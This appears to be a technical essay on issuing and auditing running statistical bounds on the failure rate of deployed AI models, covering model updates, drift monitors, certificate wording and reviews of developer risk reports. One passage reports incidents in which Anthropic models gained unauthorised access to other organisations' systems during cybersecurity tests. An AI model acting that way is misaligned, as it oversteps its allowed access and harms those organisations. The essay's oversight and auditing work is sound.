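Once a model influences outcomes, it is hard to get unbiased data for evaluating it, as the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes. Several recent methods therefore change the predictions deliberately. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign one of two predictions at random and compare how often the outcome follows each. If the two outcome rates add up to s and differ by d, a chi-squared test at the 5% level needs about

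3.84 · s(2 − s) / (2d²)

requests per group. For failure rates of 0.2% and 0.4%, this is about 5,700. The formula gives the size at which an average result only just reaches significance, so a test of that size would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 11,700 requests per group.

Gower-Winter and Krempl also tried the method on data from a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended items at random in one of three positions. Here the position stands in for the prediction, and a click is the outcome. In the full data, position appeared to affect clicks in the men's section but not in the women's. The test detected this effect in only 9% of random samples of 10,000 from the men's section, and in 52% of samples of 100,000. The effect was tiny and clicks were rare, as failures are for a good model.

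An earlier method, from *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024), tests whether requests of a given kind become more common after receiving a particular prediction. It divides requests into groups and swaps the groups' predictions at fixed intervals, for example every 1,000 requests. On two datasets with simulated feedback, the method detected all but the weakest effects almost every time. On credit card data in which only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent, it failed completely. When there was no feedback, it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, although the test's nominal level was 1%.

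In the same experiments, a standard detector that monitors the model's error rate never detected the feedback, because it reacts only when errors increase and the feedback made them less frequent. The lower-bound alarm recommended earlier has the same limitation. Gower-Winter and colleagues also found that feedback must be detected before the model has pushed the data into a stable state, because after that the distribution no longer changes, as in an urn that has settled.

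Randomising single requests can't reveal every kind of feedback. If confused customers tell others to phrase their questions differently, later requests change in both groups, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal this effect. To detect it, the operator has to randomise whole regions or teams that don't influence one another. With six regions, three for each version of the model, there is a 10% probability that all the regions with one version will have higher failure rates than all the regions with the other by chance alone. With eight regions, four for each version, that probability is 2.9%, so eight is the smallest number that can give a significant result at the 5% level.

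## Replacing or retraining the model while the certificate runs

Few operators leave a deployed model alone for long. They edit the prompt, retrain on recent failures or switch to a provider's newer release. Write theta_i for the version that served request i, and mu_i(theta) for the conditional risk of version theta on that request. "Running risk" can then mean either of two averages:

- the service average, (1/t) Σ mu_i(theta_i), which scores each version on the requests it served
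- the replay average, (1/t) Σ mu_i(theta), which scores the newest version theta on every past request, including those that its predecessors served

Chugg and colleagues bound the replay average, and the online PAC-Bayes theorems of Haddouche and Guedj can bound the service average.

Suppose the old version failed on 20 of 10,000 requests, and the operator is about to release a new version that fails on 2%. On release day, the certificate for the service average is 0.33%. If the operator replays the same requests through the new version, the new version fails about 200 times, and the bound on the replay average is 2.6%. Replaying exposes the problem before any customer encounters it, but it requires labels that can score the new replies. The counterfactual gap from the previous section also remains, because the old version's behaviour shaped the requests.

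The replay bound also needs its KL term, because a version retrained on the log could have memorised the right answers to all 10,000 requests. Without the KL term, its replay bound would then be 0.076%, however often it failed on new requests.

### The online PAC-Bayes theorems

Theorem 2.3 of Haddouche and Guedj lets both the prior and the posterior change with every request. Fix a number of requests m and a tuning number lambda. The prior P_i may depend on the record before request i, but it can't rule out models that earlier priors allowed. The posterior Q_i may depend on the whole log. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − delta,

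Σ (conditional risk under Q_i) ≤ Σ (observed loss under Q_i) + ( Σ KL(Q_i ‖ P_i) + ln(1/delta) ) / lambda + lambda m/2,

where all sums run over the m requests, and "under Q_i" means averaged over models drawn from Q_i.

Corollary 3.3 covers the case where the operator also fixes each Q_i before request i. The operator can then use Q_i itself as the prior for request i, so every KL divergence is zero:

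Σ (conditional risk under Q_i) ≤ Σ (observed loss under Q_i) + ln(1/delta)/lambda + lambda m/2.

The KL term corrects for choosing a model after seeing how it scored. If a version was fixed before request i arrived, it cannot have been chosen for its result on that request. An operator could therefore serve, each week, whichever of 100 templates did best over all earlier weeks, and the service certificate would not need the ln 100 from earlier sections. But if the operator patches the model after a failure, reruns the request and logs only the second result, the version depends on the outcome and the corollary no longer applies.

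With the best lambda, the margin for 10,000 requests is 2.45 percentage points, twice the Hoeffding margin from earlier, because the theorem has lambda m/2 where Hoeffding's lemma would give lambda m/8. The Catoni-type bound is much better here too. With 20 failures in 10,000 requests, it gives a service certificate of 0.33% whether one model version or fifty produced the log, because its supermartingale uses only the conditional mean of the logged loss.

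This keeps the penalty in the service certificate small, but the certificate describes the service's record, not the newest version. Theorem 2.3 doesn't give a useful bound on the replay average either. If the posterior puts all its probability on one of 100 templates and every prior is uniform, the theorem adds 4.6 nats for each request, or 46,000 nats in total, and the bound exceeds 100% for every lambda. The total is this large because the theorem treats the m posteriors as m separate choices, whereas Chugg and colleagues count the choice of one template once.

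The 2022 theorem holds for a single fixed horizon m and a single sequence of posteriors, because its proof applies Markov's inequality to one pair of prior and posterior. In the 2023 version of their paper on heavy-tailed losses, Haddouche and Guedj treat the first m versions as one combined model, for every m. The averages over the combined priors form a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality gives a bound that holds simultaneously for all m and all posterior sequences. This bound has variance terms in place of lambda m/2 and reduces to the 2022 formula for bounded losses.

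### A bad version with a good inheritance

In the example, the operator releases the 2% version and starts a separate certificate for it. This is the second version, so its certificate gets one sixth of the error budget under the k(k + 1) rule for restarts. The table assumes eta = 0.5 and failures at exactly the expected rate. Each of the three series of bounds has its own 5% budget.

| Requests since release (failures) | Upper bound, service | Upper bound, new version | Lower bound, new version |
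|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33% | 100% | 0% |
| 500 (10) | 0.44% | 4.9% | 0.07% |
| 1,000 (20) | 0.53% | 3.7% | 0.81% |
| 5,000 (100) | 1.07% | 2.8% | 1.40% |

After 500 requests to the new version, the service certificate's figure would be below 0.5%, although that version fails on 2% of requests. The figure is correct for the service as a whole because most requests went to the old version. If the old version had served 100,000 requests at the same failure rate, the service certificate would pass 0.5% only after the new version had served about 11,700 requests and failed on 234. The lower bound for the new version passes 0.5% after about 710 requests and 14 failures, regardless of how many requests the old version served.

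However, starting afresh means that even a good version needs many requests to earn a low bound. If the new version fails on 0.2% of requests, the same rate as the old one, the bound from its own certificate doesn't fall below 0.5% until it has served about 4,900 requests. This gives operators good reason to want to reuse the old evidence.

### Using old data to build the new prior

As after a restart, the operator can build the new version's prior from the old log and compute its certificate from new requests only. For neural networks, a common choice is to centre the prior on the old weights and add random noise with standard deviation s to each weight. If the posterior has the same noise and is centred on the new weights, then

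KL = (distance between old and new weights)² / (2s²).

With s = 0.1, an update that moves the weights by a distance of 1 gives a KL term of 50 nats. For 20 failures in 10,000 new requests and eta = 2, the bound is then 1.07%. A prior centred on zero, at a distance of 30 from the new weights, would give a KL term of 45,000 nats and make the bound vacuous. An experiment in *Information on trajectories* (2026) changed only the prior in a deep network's anytime-valid certificate. The certificate was vacuous with an uninformed prior and tight with a prior at the pretrained weights. These certificates apply to the network with the noise added.

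A prior built this way affects only the bound's KL term. The bound still divides by the number of new requests, so the same prior gives the same bound whether it was built from a hundred old requests or a million. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls this a "leaky processing pipeline".

### Recursive PAC-Bayes

To stop the leak, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, split the new model's risk into two parts. For a factor gamma, usually below 1,

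new risk = (new risk − gamma × old risk) + gamma × old risk.

Here the old risk is that of models drawn from the prior, which is the posterior from the previous step. It is the same kind of risk as the new one, so the same method can bound it, step by step, back to an uninformed prior at the first step. The bound on the old risk can use data that helped build the old model, because that model was a posterior at the previous step. Only the difference in brackets needs data that the old model hadn't seen. With T steps, each bound gets delta/T of the error budget.

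Wu and colleagues tested this on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 60,000 of clothing (Fashion MNIST), with gamma set to 1/2. The two methods with informed priors used half the data for the prior. The second also bounds the difference from a reference model, but estimates the reference model's risk from only the other half.

| Method | Digits: test error | Digits: bound | Clothing: test error | Clothing: bound |
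|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed prior | 33.5% | 45.7% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| Informed prior | 37.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| Informed prior and reference model | 15.1% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, 2 steps | 13.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
| Recursive, 8 steps | 9.7% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 24.2% |

With eight steps, the weak bound from the first step has little effect on the final bound. On the digits, the first bound was 61.2%, but seven halvings reduce its contribution to 0.5 percentage points.

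I doubt that splitting the risk helps much with a live certificate. The theorem assumes independent data from one distribution, so it doesn't cover drift. Splitting also helps mainly when the risk isn't close to zero, so there is less to gain at a failure rate of 0.2%. Wu and colleagues leave data that arrive over time to future work.

### Comparing versions where they disagree

When two versions of a model give the same answer to a request, they are both right or both wrong. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this fact to build a test for updates. The risks of the two versions can differ by at most the rate at which they disagree, and measuring that rate requires no labels.

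The same idea works with a running certificate. The old version keeps serving while the new one, already frozen, answers the same 10,000 requests in the background. Suppose the old version fails 20 times and the two disagree 15 times. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or the two disagreed, so it fails at most 35 times. Counting 35 failures gives a bound of 0.52% on the new version's running risk over those requests, under any drift. Suppose people then check only the 15 disagreements, instead of all 10,000 of the new version's answers, and find that the old version was wrong on 5 and the new one on 3. The new version then has 18 failures, and its bound is 0.30%.

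Balachandran replayed more than 14,000 streams with 785 pairs of model versions. Of the harmless updates, 56% passed without any labels. Updates that needed labels used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when requests were labelled at random. The method suits classifiers and other systems with short, fixed answers. Two chatbots rarely produce identical text, so they would disagree on almost every request, and Balachandran excludes open-ended replies scored by a judge.

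An update can also improve the average while harming particular customers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that language model updates can raise average accuracy and still break cases that used to work. None of the signals it tested, such as the new model's confidence, predicted these cases on every task.

### Dividing the error budget among versions

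If each version gets its own 95% certificate, false certificates accumulate. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) study this problem for AI agents that run statistical tests in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*. If every proposed version is bad and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes after 14 proposals is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. The paper's remedy is to give proposal r a share of the error budget proportional to 1/r², which is used up even if the proposal is rejected.

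In the experiments, a language model proposed ten successive changes to each of two agents, and the target false-positive rate was 5%. Without validation, the rate reached 9.8% for an agent that judged whether two drugs were equivalent and 18.3% for one that decided on product launches. With validation on freshly simulated data, the rates stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4%, respectively. The validated agents kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have given. The guarantee covers the simulated scenarios, so its usefulness in deployment depends on how closely they match real conditions.

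*SGM* (2025), which concerns systems that modify themselves, states the general condition that the shares must have a finite sum and be predictable, meaning that the operator sets each share before seeing the data it will be used on. The k(k + 1) rule meets this condition and gives late versions slightly larger shares than Sun and colleagues' rule does. For version 100, it adds 9.2 nats, which raises the best possible bound for 10,000 clean requests from 0.03% to 0.12%. If each version serves only 1,000 requests before the next release, the best bound for version 100 is 1.2%. The service certificate runs through all the releases and needs only one share, so a sensible plan is to give it half the budget and divide the other half among versions.

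Tolerances accumulate as well. Suppose the operator accepts any version shown to be at most 0.1 percentage points worse than its predecessor. Ten updates could then raise the failure rate from 0.2% to 1.2%, even though every comparison was correct. Regulators of medical software call this gradual decline bio-creep. It occurred regularly under policies without error control in the simulations reported in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) warns that repeated releases use up both error and tolerance budgets. The operator can avoid the tolerance problem by comparing every version with the same fixed limit. Drift is a separate problem. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points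 out that standard procedures for testing a series of updates assume identically distributed data over the whole period.

### Models that adapt to every batch

Some models change too often for each version to have its own certificate. In test-time adaptation, a classifier adjusts its parameters to each batch of incoming data without labels. This can help when the data shift, but sometimes the model collapses and assigns every input to the same class. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, monitor the service average of such a model.

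With labels, Schirmer and colleagues apply the alarm of Podkopaev and Ramdas to the changing model, including its tolerance above the original model's risk. Without labels, they use the model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus its highest class probability. Suppose the model was uncertain but correct on 4% of labelled inputs from before deployment. If it is uncertain on 30% of inputs in deployment, they infer that it is wrong on at least 26%. This inference is valid if the current share of uncertain but correct answers doesn't exceed 4% by more than the current share of confident but wrong ones.

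The experiments used 1,000 labelled calibration examples, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a permitted false-alarm probability of 20%, of which 17.5 points were allocated to the deployment data. With severe noise added to photographs, the alarm went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It did not go off on unaltered photographs or on satellite images, where the risk rose gradually but remained within the tolerance. When the researchers made a model collapse by setting its learning rate too high, the monitor detected the collapse soon afterwards.

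The assumption about uncertain answers mostly held after a short initial period, but it failed throughout for a model that did not adapt to severe noise. For methods that adapt only the last layer, the uncertainty-based bound was so loose that the alarm missed severe shifts, and a different signal worked better. Checking the assumption requires labels from deployment, so an operator without them can't tell whether the guarantee applies.

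### A monitor that kept triggering

Adaptation can also break the assumptions behind a drift alarm. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested a conformal test martingale on five real forecasting streams, including electricity and traffic data. The martingale monitored the errors of a filter that continually corrected the output of a frozen forecasting model. Whenever the martingale detected drift, it restarted and the filter adapted faster.

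At a 5% false-alarm level, all 135 runs triggered, with between 18 and 1,340 alarms each. If the scores had been exchangeable, we would expect at most about 7 runs to trigger. The alarms could still have been correct, because real streams may drift, so Han and Qu ran two controls. When they fed exchangeable artificial scores to the same martingale, at most 1 run in 60 triggered. When they ran the whole system on artificial data without drift, all 60 runs triggered, 33 to 42 times each.

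The assumption that the scores were exchangeable failed. The data in the second control had no drift, so the system's own operation must have made the scores non-exchangeable, although the experiment doesn't identify which part was responsible. One likely source of dependence is the overlap between forecasts, since each covered 96 steps and shared 95 target values with the next. Detectors that limit only the average run length also triggered in all 135 runs. A lower bound on the service average doesn't need exchangeability. It stays valid even when its own alarms trigger the retraining, provided that each loss is recorded before the next request and each version is fixed in advance.

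The repeated alarms harmed the filter on the weather stream. With one forecasting model, they kept the filter in its fast-adapting state during a difficult episode, and its error at the worst step was 12 times that of the same filter without the monitor. With the other two models, the filter diverged. Han and Qu traced the divergence to one part of the alarm response, a partial reset of the filter's uncertainty estimate. A simpler safeguard, which limits the influence of unusually large errors but has no statistical guarantee, reduced the harm from isolated bad labels about tenfold.

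## Wording and auditing a certificate that is reissued

The Monday notice, "failure rate at most 0.33%, confidence 95%", leaves out nearly everything a reader would need to check it. A fuller document could be written for a hypothetical shop whose assistant answers 200,000 customer requests a month. The shop plans to issue the certificate monthly, twelve times in all, and has set a 0.5% limit on the failure rate.

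### What each issue has to state

| Item | Entry in the February issue |
|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | Average, over all requests in the period, of the probability that each would fail, given the record before it |
| Period and population | 400,000 customer requests in English, 1 January to 28 February, excluding staff tests |
| Failure | A false statement about an order, price or refund, under version 2 of the review criteria |
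| Audits | A person reviews each request with probability 10%, by a random draw after the reply |
| Model versions | Version 3.1 only, with the same prompt throughout |
| Bound | Catoni-type, with eta fixed at 0.5 before 1 January |
| Error budget | 5% for all twelve issues: 1% for the bound since January, 2% for the monthly upper bounds and 2% for the monthly lower bounds |
| Current risk | At most 0.36% on 1 March, assuming that the conditional risk rises by at most 0.1 percentage points per 200,000 requests |
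| Expiry | 31 March |
| Events that end the claim about current risk | A new model or prompt, a change in refund policy, or an alarm |
| Events that void the bounds | Requests missing from the log, or a fault in the audit draw |

The expiry date follows from the drift assumption. The upper bound for February is 0.31%, and the assumption adds 0.05 percentage points for the first request in March. By 31 March it has added another 0.1 points, for a total of 0.46%. The total would pass the shop's limit around 12 April, so the claim has to expire before then.

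The table lists two kinds of event separately because their effects differ. If the shop changes its refund policy on 5 March, it can no longer claim anything about current risk, but the bound for January and February is still true. A fault in the records undermines the bound itself. For example, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, the AI developer Anthropic retroactively revised an earlier risk rating after finding an eleven-month gap in a classifier. A shop with a similar gap would have to withdraw the affected issues of its certificate, or recompute them with every unscored request counted as a failure.

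The population matters because the same failures can give very different rates. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first search gives a rate of about one in 47,000, and the second about one in 120 million. The larger collection included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, where such an incident was presumably much less likely.

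To check a certificate, an auditor also needs the records behind it. Li and Long list what a minimal audit report should contain, including the candidate systems with their prior weights, the stopping rule, the prompt and the parser (the code that extracts an answer from the model's output). They also store the raw outputs, because a later change to the parser could change what the certificate covers without anyone noticing. The shop should keep its transcripts for the same reason. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of each month's random seed in advance and reveal the seed afterwards. Nobody can predict from the hash which requests will be audited, but the auditor can later check that the shop reviewed exactly the requests that the seed selected.

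Checking the reviewers requires rescoring many requests. Suppose the auditor rescores 300 randomly chosen requests that the reviewers had passed and finds no missed failure. At 95% confidence, up to 1% of the passed requests could still be failures, which is four times the shop's published bound for January and February. Lowering that limit to 0.05% would take 6,000 rescorings with no missed failure.

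### A misleading sentence and its correction

Here is a sentence that the shop might be tempted to publish in February:

> Our assistant fails on at most 0.24% of requests (95% confidence).

A corrected version is longer:

> For the 400,000 requests we received from 1 January to 28 February, the average probability of failure was at most 0.24%, based on a random audit of 10% of them. All the bounds in the twelve issues of this certificate hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. This bound does not cover later requests.

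The present tense in "fails" makes a bound on past requests read like a promise about future ones. The short sentence also confuses the average probability of failure with the share of requests that actually failed. An average probability of 0.24% means 960 expected failures in 400,000 requests, but the actual number could be somewhat higher by chance.

### Three monthly issues

The ledger below shows the first three issues. The shop has one frozen model, so the KL divergence is zero. The upper bounds use eta = 0.5 and the lower bounds eta = 0.3. Each monthly bound gets one twelfth of its 2% share, and the alarm goes off when a month's lower bound exceeds 0.5%.

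| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Failures found by the audits | 30 | 36 | 150 |
| Upper bound since 1 January | 0.25% | 0.24% | 0.48% |
| Upper bound for the month | 0.27% | 0.31% | 1.03% |
| Lower bound for the month | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.55% |
| Alarm | off | off | on |

The audits find 20% more failures in February than in January, and the monthly upper bound rises from 0.27% to 0.31%. The cumulative bound since January still falls, because its fixed allowance of 4.6 nats for statistical error is now spread over twice as many requests, which outweighs the extra failures. Although this bound did fall, a headline such as "certified failure rate improves again" would wrongly suggest that the assistant had improved.

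In March, the upper bound on average risk since the January launch is 0.48%, so the shop can still show that this average is within the limit. But the average risk in March alone is at least 0.55%. Both statements can be true, and the shop should act on the alarm.

The shop should also act before the end of the month. The lower bound is time-uniform, so the shop can check it after every audit. If the failures are spread evenly over March, the bound passes 0.5% on about 20 March, after 128,000 requests. If the shop waits until the 31st to check, about 540 more customers will have received a false answer by then.

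The March figures also refute the drift assumption in the February issue. If the conditional risk rises by at most 0.1 points per 200,000 requests, March's average can exceed February's by at most 0.1 points. That would put March's average at 0.41% or less, but its lower bound is 0.55%. The shop has to withdraw the claim about current risk and explain why, but its bound on January and February is unaffected.

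### What 95% means over a series of issues

As with the Monday notices, the 95% applies to the whole series. A regulator who collects twelve-issue ledgers from 200 shops should therefore expect up to ten of them to contain a false bound. To be 95% confident in all 200 ledgers at once, the regulator would have to give each shop a budget of 0.025%. This adds 5.3 nats to every bound and raises the shop's February figure from 0.24% to 0.27%.

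The 95% is not the probability that the February figure is true given the data. If a complete recount showed that the average probability of failure had been 0.3%, the figure of 0.24% would be false. To calculate the probability that a particular issue of the certificate is correct, a reader needs a prior belief about the failure rate as well as the log.

Suppose the shop publishes in January and February, but withholds the March figures because it dislikes them. Because the bound since January is time-uniform, withholding them doesn't invalidate the earlier figures. But customers who look up the latest figure will find 0.24%, when the assistant's average risk in March was more than twice that. Fixed publication dates and an expiry date make this less likely to mislead customers, because after 31 March everyone can see that the February certificate has expired.

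Customers and regulators may also ask for separate figures for groups such as refunds and deliveries, which must then share the budget. Priye and colleagues calculated how many examples a system needs to show an error rate of at most 10%. With a true error rate of 5%, a single group needs 179 examples to have an 80% chance of getting its certificate, and each of fifty groups needs 450. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty needs 13,407, so being close to the limit increases the number of examples needed much more than reporting on many groups does.

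### How much evidence rare failures need

Some failures are unacceptable even once in a million requests, unlike a false statement about a delivery date, which is a nuisance. To certify a rate of one in a million at 95% confidence, an operator needs ln(20) × 1,000,000, or about 3 million, audited requests without a failure. At the shop's rate of about 20,000 audits a month and five minutes per request, this would take twelve and a half years and 250,000 hours of review.

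Even then, the shop would probably not get its certificate unless the assistant was far better than required. An assistant that averages one failure per million requests has a 5% chance of getting through 3 million without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. If the certificate allows some failures, the Catoni-type bound with eta = 0.69 comes within a factor of two of the observed failure rate after about ten failures, which takes nearly 10 million audits at one failure per million requests.

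Aircraft and nuclear plant engineers met this problem long ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would appear after 114 years on average.

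An online assistant can collect requests much faster than an aircraft collects flying hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone must check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. They add that testing is harder still if the failure probability changes over time, because the tester must then estimate it separately for each moment. A running certificate avoids these separate estimates by bounding only the average failure probability over time.

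Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem through Bayesian statistics. If a program has run for t0 hours without failure and its failure rate is constant, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

((b + t0) / (b + t0 + t))^a,

where a and b describe the observer's beliefs before the test. For an observer who starts in ignorance, this becomes t0/(t0 + t), so there is an even chance that the program will last another t0 hours. An even chance of a million hours therefore requires a million hours of testing. With a = 1, the number b works like failure-free hours that the observer has already seen. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million more must start with b = 999,000, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

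Fixing failures as they appear improves a system less with each repair, because the common faults show up first and later repairs remove rarer ones. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.7-fold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they saw to rule this out was another long run without failure.

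### Evidence from outside the log

If an operator can't get enough confidence from the log, they can look for other kinds of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They objected to readers who had taken a universal limit from it, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because what an operator can show depends on the system and the evidence. They also argued that good engineering practice and proofs are best seen as evidence that a system has no faults, not as evidence for a particular low failure rate. They call the probability that a system has no faults its probability of perfection.

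An example shows how much this can help. Suppose the shop is 90% confident that its assistant can never reveal a customer's address, because the software gives it no access to addresses. In the remaining 10% of cases, it reveals one with some unknown constant probability p per request. Let x = (1 − p)^n be the chance that n requests pass without a leak. After n clean requests, the probability of at least one leak in the next n is

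0.1 x(1 − x) / (0.9 + 0.1x).

This is at most 2.6% for every value of p, even if p is uncertain. With no prior knowledge, the 1993 formula gives about 50%.

The calculation depends on the 90% confidence being justified. An engineer can inspect which databases the assistant can reach, but it is hard to see what would justify the same confidence that a language model never gives wrong medical advice. If somebody connects the address database in March, the earlier clean requests also stop supporting the claim, so the list of events that end the claim should include that connection.

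Testing is easier than it was in 1993 because operators can now simulate requests in huge numbers. Littlewood and Strigini note that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test setup is sound and whether the program that scores the results can be trusted. For language models, much of that doubt concerns the automated judge. If the judge catches only half of all leaks, the operator needs 6 million clean requests instead of 3 million. That catch rate is difficult to measure for a kind of failure that has never occurred.

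### Safety cases, regulation and reviews of risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In proposals for continually updated safety cases, engineers attach measurable indicators to the argument's claims and reconsider a claim when its indicator passes a threshold. The bounds in the ledger could serve as indicators for failures that happen often enough to be counted.

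Article 72 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and use them to check that it still complies with the Act. These duties do not apply yet. The article lets providers choose the statistical method, so they could comply with figures that are much weaker than a running certificate, or much better explained.

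Developers of the most capable models also publish recurring reports on catastrophic risks. Anthropic updates its report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August issue, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has a section on coverage dates and lists sudden changes in capabilities as a limitation, but its conclusions are ratings in words. For example, Anthropic raised its rating for the threat of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Nobody can compute such a rating from a failure count, because the catastrophes haven't happened.

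The research group METR reviewed that rating in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the rating was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment. If limited capabilities are the main reason for a low rating, the rating should no longer hold for a more capable model, much as a new version ends the shop's claim about current risk. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

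Two later reviews drew on much more non-public information. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The shop's March issue likewise combines an acceptable average with an active alarm, and a report that gave only one of the two would mislead. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on much of it. The shop needs to withhold less, because it can publish its counts and settings without revealing any customer's message.

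In May 2026, METR (2026) published the original and an updated version of a review of the previous Risk Report, with an appendix on the differences. The shop could do the same whenever it corrects a certificate it has issued. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope, but a failure-rate bound can't be extended to new versions in that way. In a progress report from June 2026, METR (2026) considers it more promising to assess a whole company periodically than to assess one model when it is released.

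### Whether to call the number a certificate

There is a good case for the word "certificate". Learning theorists already use it for bounds of this kind, the issuer commits to the method before the data arrive, and anyone with the log can recompute the result. The ledger's entries are precise enough to verify or disprove, and few statements about AI risk are as easy to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too vague for anyone to do either.

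Most people think of a certificate as an approval that an independent body grants to a product. The shop issues its own certificate, which covers a past period, and can publish it without meeting any threshold. The word "certificate" also draws attention to a verdict, whereas Cotra wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for readers to reach their own. Strigini (2025) observed in the talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that even expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong. Giving a bound an impressive name could lead readers to trust claims that the bound doesn't support.

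Some safety engineers would drop the number too. Littlewood and Strigini report that colleagues they respect consider probabilities for design faults a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that disagreements about safety practices are about how often accidents will happen, so settling them requires probabilities. They count it as a benefit if the calculation reveals little ground for confidence before deployment.

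The number is worth keeping, but "certificate" is a poor title for a public document. The shop could call its monthly issue an "audited failure record" and use "certificate" only in the technical appendix, next to the formula and the error budget. If an outside body later checks the log, the audit draw and a large enough sample of the reviews, it could endorse the bound for the period it checked.
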